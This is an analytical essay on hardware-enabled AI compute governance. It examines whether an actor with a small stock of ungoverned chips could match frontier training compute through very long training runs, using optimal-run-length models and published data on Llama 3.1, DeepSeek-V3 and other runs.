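# Training for longer on fewer ungoverned chips, and what limits the length of a training run

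## Why the length of a training run matters for hardware governance

Hardware-enabled governance is a family of proposals for enforcing rules on AI development through the chips that do the computing. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, so a government or treaty body that could see or limit what those chips do would have some control over who can build the most powerful models. No version of the idea covers every chip. Some chips are older than the controls, some come from a state's own factories, and others are smuggled. An actor with a small stock of such chips might try to compensate by letting one training run go on for years, until it has done as much computing as a large cluster does in a few months.

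### What a training run is

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained model into a useful one. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the stage that takes most of the computing, the chips process a batch of text split into small fragments called tokens. They compare the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This cycle, called a step, then repeats with the next batch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The batches grew to 16 million tokens, and the schedule was 1.2 million steps long. A shorter stage, post-training, then trains the model to follow instructions.

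The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which the run can resume after an interruption. Run length is the calendar time from the start of a run to its end, including stoppages.

The size of a run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed, the number of operations a chip or cluster does per second. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, that gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure the Llama Team reports.

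### What chip-level controls aim at, and what they miss

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would have nothing comparable to measure, because a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a permitted one. This is why there is interest in putting the controls on the chip itself.

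*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an early and detailed design. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a random sample of chips against those records. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could secretly build up a stock of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and adds a second processor to the chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. That processor could verify claims about how the owner uses the chip, or enforce rules such as a limit on a model's total training compute. The chip's owner alone or a quorum of states could set the rules. Many variants now exist, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms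 into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

Ungoverned hardware means AI chips that are not subject to any registration, monitoring or on-chip control. The most obvious source is older chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme requires, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find these chips. The problem has changed little since. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), mainly new chips would have full on-chip guarantees, while older ones would keep working for years with weak guarantees or none.

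Chips that block forbidden work can reassure a treaty partner only after someone has located the factories that make chips, and perhaps the older clusters too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects that search to rely on satellite images and other means outside the chip. It also describes the security problems of on-chip controls as severe and unsolved, so a governed chip can become ungoverned if its owner defeats the controls. If the flaw is in the design, fixing it could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Shavit deliberately excludes consumer graphics cards from his scheme, because policing them would mean surveillance of people's personal computers. These cards can still train large models, though less efficiently.

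Shavit concludes that the unmonitored chips set a lower bound on the size of training run that his system can reliably detect. He expects the older chips to matter less as newer ones get faster. But the bound also depends on how long the chips are assumed to run, because a stock of chips has a speed, measured in FLOP/s, while the size of a training run is a total, measured in FLOP. A stock that looks harmless if a run is assumed to last three months can do forty times as much computation in ten years.

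### Half the chips, twice the time

Four quantities determine the training compute of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the rate its manufacturer states. Nvidia lists 989 trillion (about 9.9 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s for the H100, the chip on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, in the 16-bit number format common in training, and 1,979 trillion in a coarser 8-bit format. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware whose peak 16-bit speed matches that of one H100.

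Clusters train below their peak speed because their chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory and from each other. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful training, is typically 30 to 50 per cent. The Llama Team reports 38 to 43 per cent for its largest model.

If the training compute, the type of chip and the utilisation are fixed, the number of chips multiplied by the training time is constant, so half the chips can do the same work in twice the time. The worry about long runs on ungoverned hardware depends on this claim.

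A smaller cluster can perform the same computation as a larger one by taking longer over each training step. At the speed the Llama Team reports, 16,384 chips process a batch of 16 million tokens in about six seconds. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 98 seconds to process the same batch and, apart from rounding differences, would produce the same parameters.

Meta's figures allow a rough check at full scale. The company trained on 8,192 chips for one stage of the run and on 16,384 for another, at the same sequence length and batch size. Each chip ran at 430 trillion FLOP/s in the smaller configuration and 400 trillion in the larger, because spreading one batch over more chips reduces efficiency somewhat. Halving the cluster would therefore have made the work take 1.86 times as long rather than twice as long, so the smaller cluster has a slight advantage in efficiency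 per chip.

*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, similarly argues that in principle nothing stops a developer from training a bigger model for longer, provided the model and the working data of its training fit in the chips' memory. It treats chip failures along the way as an engineering problem. Developers have nonetheless grown their runs mainly by adding chips. The first Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow, was trained on 8 chips for 12 hours. Llama 3.1 405B used about 2,000 times as many chips and took about 160 times as long. Runs of more than six months remain rare.

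### Two documented runs from 2024

Published figures for two models make it possible to quantify the claim. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives the full training as 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those chip-hours, or a little under two months. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B gives 30.84 million H100-hours, and the largest configuration had 16,384 chips.

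Dividing the original run's chip-hours by the number of chips in smaller clusters gives the following run lengths, assuming each chip works as efficiently as it did in the original run.

| Model | Chip-hours | On the full cluster | On a tenth | On a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | 2,048 chips: 57 days | 205 chips: 1.6 years | 20 chips: 15.5 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 16,384 chips: 78 days | 1,638 chips: 2.1 years | 164 chips: 21.5 years |

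The last column is included only for completeness, since nobody plans a 20-year training run and 20 chips might not even have enough memory to hold DeepSeek-V3. The column for a tenth of the chips is more worrying, because about 26 ordinary servers with eight chips each could in principle have trained DeepSeek-V3 in 19 months. A state could easily wait that long, and perhaps a company could too.

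The Llama row slightly understates the run's length because it assumes that all 16,384 chips worked from the first day, which they did not. DeepSeek's total chip-hours have drawn more suspicion, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which compares the same two totals, mentions these doubts. The model's stated size and data partly support the total. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over the reported pre-training chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak. Meta's compute and chip-hours give almost exactly the same rate. DeepSeek's chip-hours are therefore ordinary for a model of the stated size, especially since it did much of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format. Anyone who doubts the total has to doubt the stated size or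 data, or point to what the total omits. DeepSeek says it leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, which an actor with few chips would also have to fit in.

The comparison also shows a weakness of FLOP as a measure. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, or better, on roughly an eleventh of the chip-hours. Part of the gap arose because Meta chose a model that uses all its parameters for every token, to keep training stable. Another part comes from algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. To compare models across years, researchers therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

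### Where the frontier stands in 2026

Both models date from 2024, and the largest training runs have since grown. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the largest known run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 13 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and about 150 times that of DeepSeek-V3. Larger runs may already exist, because the developers of several large models have published too little for a direct estimate, and Epoch AI infers their compute from test scores or other measures of quality. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of 2026 may well be several times bigger.

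Hardware has grown along with the runs. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's September figures has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site of that size could do the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B in about a day and a half, if one run could use the whole site efficiently.

Newer chips shorten a given training run even when the number of chips stays the same. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (November 2026) that Nvidia had reached 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in training on 12,288 of its GB300 chips. At that speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 34 days. For DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia claims 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GB300, which would cut the pre-training from 2.66 million chip-hours to about 550,000, or from 54 days to 11 on the same number of chips. These speeds show how quickly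 a fixed amount of training compute becomes routine, although both are Nvidia's own measurements and an actor outside the rules might never obtain a GB300.

Another example is a training run announced in September 2026 in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model is openly developed and trained on donated computing. It has 23 billion active parameters and will be trained on 18 trillion tokens, with pre-training due to end on 1 December. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, or three quarters of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Open Athena describes the run as the largest open and live training run in history.

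An actor who spends years reaching the scale of 2024 training runs will thus end up far behind the leaders. That gap is quite reassuring if the rules are meant to stop a rival from catching up. But if they are meant to keep certain actors from ever getting a particular dangerous capability, what matters is whether those actors can reach the required compute, however far behind the frontier they are.

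### A thousand chips for three years

The rest of the argument uses the example of an actor who has ungoverned hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s, runs it at 40 per cent utilisation and wants to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. This target is useful because Meta documented the training run well, and because the run used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

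The cluster's useful speed is 1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At that speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 96 million seconds, or 1,110 days (about three years). The cluster does 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP of useful training in a year.

The run would take four years at 30 per cent utilisation and a little under two and a half at 50. The round figure of three years assumes 40 per cent and a run that goes well. Forty per cent is somewhat generous as an average over calendar time, because it leaves no room for stoppages. Meta's own 30.84 million chip-hours, which correspond to about 35 per cent utilisation, would take 1,000 H100s three and a half years.

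The same 1,000 H100-equivalents could easily do the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3, in a little over three months. Grok 4 would take them 40 years, which is impractical. Llama 3.1 405B falls in between, so whether they could train it depends on how long a training run can last in practice.

A thousand H100-equivalents is also very little hardware by 2026 standards. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* series, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A register that missed 0.05% of that quarter's TPU shipments would miss enough chips to build the whole example cluster.

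The identity doesn't limit how long a training run can last, but four other kinds of limit might. First, methods and chips improve during a long run, so beyond a certain length an actor does better to start later. In the simplest model that length is 1/g years, where g is the continuous yearly rate of improvement, and Epoch AI estimates it at about nine months for developers who can use the improvements. Second, an actor with a small cluster has to fit the model in the cluster's memory, find enough data for years of training, and set aside some chips for experiments. Third, chips fail and wear out, and an actor outside the rules may have trouble replacing them. Fourth, a longer run gives inspectors and intelligence services more time to find the cluster.

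## The optimal length of a training run

An actor who starts a three-year training run today commits to today's methods for three years. A second actor with the same chips can wait a year, adopt methods published in the meantime, and perhaps still finish first. If progress is steady, a short calculation gives the run length beyond which it is better to wait.

### The best start for a fixed deadline

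Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) did this calculation for Epoch AI in *The longest training run*. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants as much training compute as possible by a deadline T. The developer chooses a date S to buy chips and start the run. Starting later gets better chips for the same money but leaves less time to use them.

Price-performance, the speed in FLOP/s that a dollar buys, grows exponentially:

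H(t) = H₀ × exp(gt)

Here t is the time in years, H₀ is today's price-performance and g is the yearly growth rate. A developer who buys chips at time S keeps them for the whole run, so the speed per dollar stays at H(S) until the deadline. The run lasts T − S years, and the compute it delivers per dollar is

F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

To find the best start, differentiate with respect to S and set the result to zero:

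dF/dS = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

H(S) is never zero, so the bracket has to be, and that gives

T − S = 1/g

In the bracket, g(T − S) is the gain from a short delay, since the chips will be faster for all of the remaining time, and −1 is the loss, since less time will remain. The gain is larger while more than 1/g years remain, so the developer should wait until 1/g years remain and then start.

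Suppose chips get 32 per cent faster each year. If a training run must end in ten years, waiting a year to start it removes a tenth of the computing time, but the faster chips raise total computation by 19 per cent. If the run must end in two years, the same wait removes half the computing time, and total computation falls by about a third.

The optimal length depends only on how fast things improve, not on the deadline, the budget or the starting level H₀. A developer with a thousandth of another's budget therefore has the same optimal run length, and in this calculation a shortage of chips is not a reason to run them for longer.

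Better methods fit into the same formula. If chips, methods and budgets all improve or grow exponentially, effective compute is proportional to their product, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. The optimal length is then 1 divided by that sum, provided the developer fixes the chips and the methods at the start of the run.

Missing the optimal length by a few months makes little difference, but a run several times too long falls far short of the best possible result. A run of length L that ends at the deadline achieves a share gL × exp(1 − gL) of that result. The share is 82 per cent at half the optimal length, 74 per cent at twice the optimal length and 20 per cent at four times the optimal length.

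### The best start for a fixed target

Assuming a deadline makes sense for a developer in a race, but an actor with ungoverned hardware may care more about getting one particular capability as soon as possible. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, had already solved that version of the problem in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They asked when a researcher with a long calculation should buy a computer if the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. The algebra is sound, although the paper is partly a joke and, according to a footnote, took two days to write.

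Let C be the compute that the task needs with today's methods, and R the amount that the actor's hardware can do in a year today. After a wait of S years, improvements have made the actor exp(gS) times as effective, so the run takes C/(R × exp(gS)) years. The time from now until the end is

S + C/(R × exp(gS))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − g × C/(R × exp(gS)) = 0, or C/(R × exp(gS)) = 1/g

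The left side of the second equation is the length of the run, so the best run again lasts 1/g. Solving for the wait gives S = (1/g) × ln(gC/R). If the task would take less than 1/g with what the actor has today, S is negative and the actor should start immediately.

With a doubling every 18 months, 1/g is 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues consider a calculation that would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today. The researcher's best choice is to wait a year, buy a faster computer and run the calculation on it for 26 months. It then finishes 3.25 months earlier than if the researcher had started immediately.

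The same formula applies to the actor with 1,000 H100-equivalents, who needs 36 months to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If this actor never gets another chip but can use published methods, and those methods become three times as compute-efficient each year, a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B will need only a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two. The growth rate g is ln 3, or 1.10 per year, so 1/g is 10.9 months. The optimal wait is 10.9 × ln(36/10.9), or 13 months. The run then takes 11 months, and the actor finishes 24 months from now instead of 36.

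| Wait before starting | Compute needed by then | Length of run | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 36 months | 36 months |
| 6 months | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 months | 27 months |
| 13 months | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 months | 24 months |
| 18 months | 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 months | 25 months |
| 24 months | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 months | 28 months |
| 34 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 months | 36 months |

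In the last row, an actor who leaves the chips idle for almost three years and then trains for under two months finishes at about the same time as one who starts training on the first day.

Waiting also reduces the compute a run needs, which matters for any rule that sets its limit in FLOP. An actor that waits 18 months stays below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and finishes only one month later than the optimum. Its model would be as capable as one that needed nearly four times the threshold to train in 2024. A FLOP limit meant to keep a given capability out of reach therefore has to fall over time.

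If the actor has a three-year deadline instead of a fixed target, the best plan is to wait 25 months and train for the last 11. That gives three times the effective compute of a run that starts now.

Under the fixed-target formula, a smaller stock of chips also hardly changes the optimal length of the run. With 100 H100-equivalents, a run started today would take 30 years. The best plan is to wait 38 months and again train for 11, which reaches the target in a little over four years. Each halving of the hardware adds only 7.6 months of waiting. These figures should not be taken too literally, because methods would have to be 33 times as efficient as today's by the time the run starts, and 100 chips might be inadequate for other reasons, such as too little memory. But if methods do keep improving at this rate and keep reaching the actor, cutting the hardware delays the result much less than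 proportionally.

### What the measured rates imply

Sevilla and colleagues took their growth rates from the data available in 2022. The price-performance of GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, was doubling every 2.46 years, a rate of 0.281 a year. For methods, they used Hernandez and Brown's measurement of a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, a rate of 0.541. The compute of large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months. Better chips accounted for part of that growth, and rising budgets for the remaining 1.03.

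Different combinations of these rates lead to very different limits for a developer who cannot change hardware during the run.

| What improves during the wait | Growth rate g | As a yearly factor | Optimal run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 1.3 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 2.3 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 3.7 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.4 | 6.5 months |

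The article was corrected in 2023, but some of its text still gives the old shortest limit of 2.5 or 3 months, so people who quote it sometimes disagree about what it found. The table above uses the corrected results.

If only chips improved, the limit would be 3.6 years and a three-year run would be reasonable. Progress in methods lowers the limit to little more than a year, but the rate of that progress was also the least certain input. Hernandez and Brown's data came from image recognition rather than language models, and Sevilla and colleagues suspected that some kinds of algorithmic progress had been faster since.

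They expected real runs to be shorter than these limits. Progress is uneven and hard to predict, and they borrowed the principle from portfolio theory that someone unsure of the future should avoid tying up capital in long projects. Breakdowns and bugs also make developers throw away half-finished runs. They concluded that, at the current rate of hardware progress, notable models would probably never train for more than about four years, at least while developers try to get the most compute per dollar.

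Epoch AI repeated the calculation in 2025 with newer estimates. It assumed threefold algorithmic progress a year (90 per cent confidence interval 2 to 6) and 1.35-fold growth in hardware price-performance (1.25 to 1.47). The sum of ln 3 and ln 1.35 is 1.40, so the optimal length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in both inputs gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left out rising budgets this time because it believes that developers can add newly bought chips to a run that is already under way.

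Hardware progress may have sped up a little since. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Using that figure instead of the 35 per cent shortens the optimum only to 8.0 months, because methods contribute most of the combined rate. Changing the estimate for methods would matter far more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts progress at the frontier of algorithmic quality at around ninefold a year, which would cut the optimum to less than five months.

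The formula for the share shows how much an actor loses by missing the optimal length. The next table compares runs of different lengths that all end on the same date.

| Run length | Share of the best result if only methods improve (3 times a year) | Share if chips also improve (1.35 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 67% |
| 6 months | 86% | 94% |
| 12 months | nearly 100% | 94% |
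| 24 months | 66% | 46% |
| 36 months | 33% | 17% |

A run of about nine months, often quoted as the limit, yields the most effective compute, but anything from six months to a year is close to the best. A two-year run loses a third of the effective compute, which is still tolerable for a developer who can't buy newer chips. A three-year run loses two thirds. A developer may have good reasons to train for well over nine months, but each further year loses more effective compute than the one before.

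### How long training runs have lasted

Epoch AI also estimates that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (interval 1.3 to 1.5) among language models that were in the top five by training compute when they came out. The estimate uses 38 models with a known or estimated duration. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach the optimal length in May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

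Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If developers stop extending runs, training compute across the field will grow more slowly unless they add chips faster. Longer runs also make each model more expensive, because they use the same cluster for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives this as one reason why training costs have grown faster than the hardware cost of the leading clusters.

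For the wider set of notable models, Epoch AI finds slower growth, about 1.2 times a year since 2010. It has published the underlying list up to July 2025, and the individual entries make the 2027 crossing look less certain than the trend suggests. These are some of the larger language models on it:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
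| Gopher | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

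The last six rows are the only models on the list above 10²⁵ FLOP, and each trained for between 89 and 104 days. Run length rose steeply up to GPT-4 and then stayed at about three months, while training compute grew 17-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 3. A trend that grows 1.4-fold a year and reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 implies runs of about four months in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3 after a three-month run. This is a small sample, and some of the durations are probably estimates. But if the largest runs have settled at three months, there will be no crossing in 2027.

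There is little data from 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the American start-up Arcee AI trained the base model of its Trinity-Large-Thinking on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 33 days. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena's Marin run should take about three months. Neither model is at the frontier, where runs would by now last about seven months if the trend had continued. Leading developers publish too little about their largest runs for outsiders to check this.

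The longest runs on the list are more relevant to an actor with little hardware, because smaller developers carried them out. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days, the longest of any language model on the list, followed by EXAONE 4.0, a 2025 model from LG AI Research, at 133 days. Both runs averaged about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (compute divided by duration), which is what 600 H100-equivalents deliver at 40 per cent utilisation. Falcon-180B's developer therefore kept a training run going for six months at a lower speed than the 1,000-chip example assumes. Grok 3 took half as long as Falcon-180B, at about 185 times the speed.

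Two runs on the list lasted longer still, though no run came near three years. Both trained game-playing systems rather than language models. OpenAI Five took 296 days and DreamerV3 took 272. DreamerV3 used so little compute that its average speed was about a hundredth of a single H100's peak, so it is weak evidence about what a cluster can do. OpenAI Five is the better precedent for a run of nearly ten months, though it used less than a five-hundredth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

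### Whether developers choose run lengths this way

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023) tested the 2022 calculation against real training runs. It was a student project from a mentorship programme between Epoch AI researchers and the Harvard AI Safety Team. The students began with 746 runs from Epoch AI's datasets, but most lacked a duration, leaving only 95 for most of the analysis. For each of these 95 runs, they looked up the chip, its release year and, where possible, its price.

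The longest of the 95 runs lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That exceeded the strictest limit, which the project put at 5.4 months after updating the rate of algorithmic progress, but none of the others. It is also shorter than the 6.5 months in Epoch AI's corrected table. But a limit can hold even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, so the project also checked whether developers behave as the reasoning assumes.

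The average run used a chip that was 2.54 years old, with roughly half the speed per dollar of the best available at the time. If developers had delayed their runs to get better chips, they would have used recent ones. Longer runs should also have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs in the same year, because their developers had bought earlier. The project found this pattern only in 2016, which had only four data points.

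The last check concerned compute per dollar. If developers had already picked the best length, longer runs should not have been systematically better value. They were, and strongly so. The pattern also held among runs of more than 100 hours and among those above 10²⁰ FLOP, where the correlation had an R² of about 0.85. (An R² of 1 would mean that one quantity perfectly predicts the other.)

This last result is a weaker objection than it looks. Compute per dollar is speed per dollar multiplied by run length, and run lengths in the data span several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation is almost inevitable, as the project acknowledges. The result does suggest that most developers stop well before a longer run would stop being worthwhile. This is consistent with the optimum being an upper limit on run length, but not with developers aiming for it.

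The project also asked researchers directly. Many did not reply or said they could not share the information. People on the chat server of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, answered that hardware and software progress is too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed the hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. The project concluded with more than 95 per cent confidence that the calculation does not describe how developers had chosen run lengths in the past, and with 85 per cent confidence that it would not do so in the future, but it still found the limits plausible. Using the longest run in the data and the trend in yearly maximums, it made a rough estimate that runs before 2030 would last at most about six months. Epoch AI's later list includes OpenAI Five at 296 days, so that estimate looks too low even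 for past runs.

There are three objections to the assumptions behind these findings. The first is that hardware improves in steps. New chips arrive every one or two years, so a developer who postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually buy the same chip. Epoch AI found, for example, that performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If only hardware mattered, the optimal run length would have been 17 years in the slow period and 17 months in the fast one, so no developer could have planned on the average.

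When methods also improve threefold a year, however, the optimum moves only between about 7 and 10 months. Sevilla and colleagues expected that stepwise progress would occasionally shift the best length by a few months, and argued that this would not change their main conclusions. Methods may improve in steps too, which would make any single decision about how long to train less predictable than the formula suggests.

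Another objection is that chips are still useful after a run. The 2022 calculation counts their full price as a cost of one run, but developers go on to use them for the next model or rent them out. Buying chips shortly before the deadline is therefore much cheaper than the calculation assumes, so developers have less reason to lengthen a run.

A developer who could rent any number of chips for any period would do best to wait until the last moment and then train very briefly on an enormous cluster. Nobody can do quite that, because one run can use only so many chips efficiently, but the example shows that the optimal length depends heavily on whether the developer owns the hardware. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation does not cover developers who rent a small part of the available capacity.

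Reuse and renting both favour shorter runs, so neither undermines 1/g as an upper limit. All three objections also concern buying hardware, but the 1,000-chip actor already owns its chips and waits only for better methods. The 11-month result therefore depends on how fast methods improve for that actor, not on when new chips come out or what they cost.

A further objection is that developers rarely work to a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues answered this in 2022 by considering competition among many developers who start runs at different times. In any given quarter, the developer with the most compute-intensive model will be the one whose run was closest to the optimal length. Those who train for much longer or shorter fall behind, even if no one has calculated the optimum.

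Later training runs don't support this very well. Grok 3 had by far the most training compute of any model on Epoch AI's list, but it trained for only 90 days, about a third of the optimal length. This is probably because the optimum is flat. A three-month run reaches 67 per cent of the best possible result, so extending it to 8.6 months would have multiplied the effective compute by 1.5. When frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 1.5 is worth about three months of growth, and a developer with money can get it by buying more chips.

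Sevilla later replied to the student project in a comment beneath *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*. As Sevilla understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late; the comment does not claim that they decide by this calculation. Sevilla also cites newer data showing that the training runs of notable models had grown about 30 per cent longer each year over the past decade. At that rate, large runs would grow from 90 days to about nine months by 2030. Sevilla still expects runs to be limited to roughly a year, at least while hardware and methods keep improving as fast as in recent years.

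If Sevilla is right about their motives, commercial developers stop after three months because they want to release a product before their rivals. An actor who trains a model in secret on ungoverned chips may have no such reason to hurry, so these three-month runs are a poor guide to how long that actor would train. Better methods would still give the actor a reason to start later and train for less time, but only if it can obtain them.

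## How the optimal length changes for an actor without new chips

Sevilla and colleagues designed the 1/g rule for developers who can buy better chips and raise their budgets every year. An actor limited to a fixed stock of ungoverned chips, which can only shrink as some fail, can do neither. The rule's g combines growth rates for hardware, methods and spending, and only the rate for methods still applies to this actor.

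In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) puts current annual growth at 1.37 times for computing per dollar, 3 times for the efficiency of methods and 3.5 times for spending on frontier models. The equivalent continuous rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which together give an optimal run length of 4.5 months. An actor without new chips gains only from better methods, so its optimum is 10.9 months. If smuggling added 10 per cent to its stock of chips each year, the optimum would fall only slightly, to 10 months.

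The answer now depends on how fast methods improve, and the main estimates range from 3 times a year to 60. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a rate of about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of 6, besides its ninefold figure for the frontier of algorithmic quality. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Rahman works there too.)

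The table applies these rates to the actor with 1,000 H100-equivalents, whose run would take 36 months if it started now. The target is the performance that 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve with today's methods. Matching Llama 3.1 405B itself now takes much less compute than it did when the model was released in 2024, as DeepSeek-V3 showed within five months of that release.

| Yearly gain in the efficiency of methods | Source | Optimal run length | Best wait | Finished after |
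|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 10.9 months | 13.0 months | 24.0 months |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6.7 months | 11.3 months | 18.0 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 4.3 months | 9.2 months | 13.5 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted mean | 2.9 months | 7.4 months | 10.3 months |

A three-year run is too long at any of these rates. Starting immediately would be best only if methods improved by less than 40 per cent a year.

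Waiting a year before starting is a low-risk choice for an actor who doesn't know the true rate. After that year, the 36-month run takes 12 months if the rate is 3, 6 months if it is 6, and a little over 2 months if it is 16. The actor then finishes after a total of 24, 18 or 14 months, close to the best possible in each case. Even if methods improve by only a factor of 1.5 a year, it finishes after 36 months, the same as if it had started at once. Waiting delays the finish only if progress is slower than that, or if the new methods don't reach the actor.

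### How researchers measured each rate

Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard test texts, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. They started from an established formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants. To capture progress, a modified version of the formula replaces N and D with effective amounts that grow exponentially with the year, so each parameter and token counts for more in a newer model. The fitted growth rates show how much smaller the model and its data can be a year later at the same loss. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so multiplying the two reduction factors gives the reduction in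 compute.

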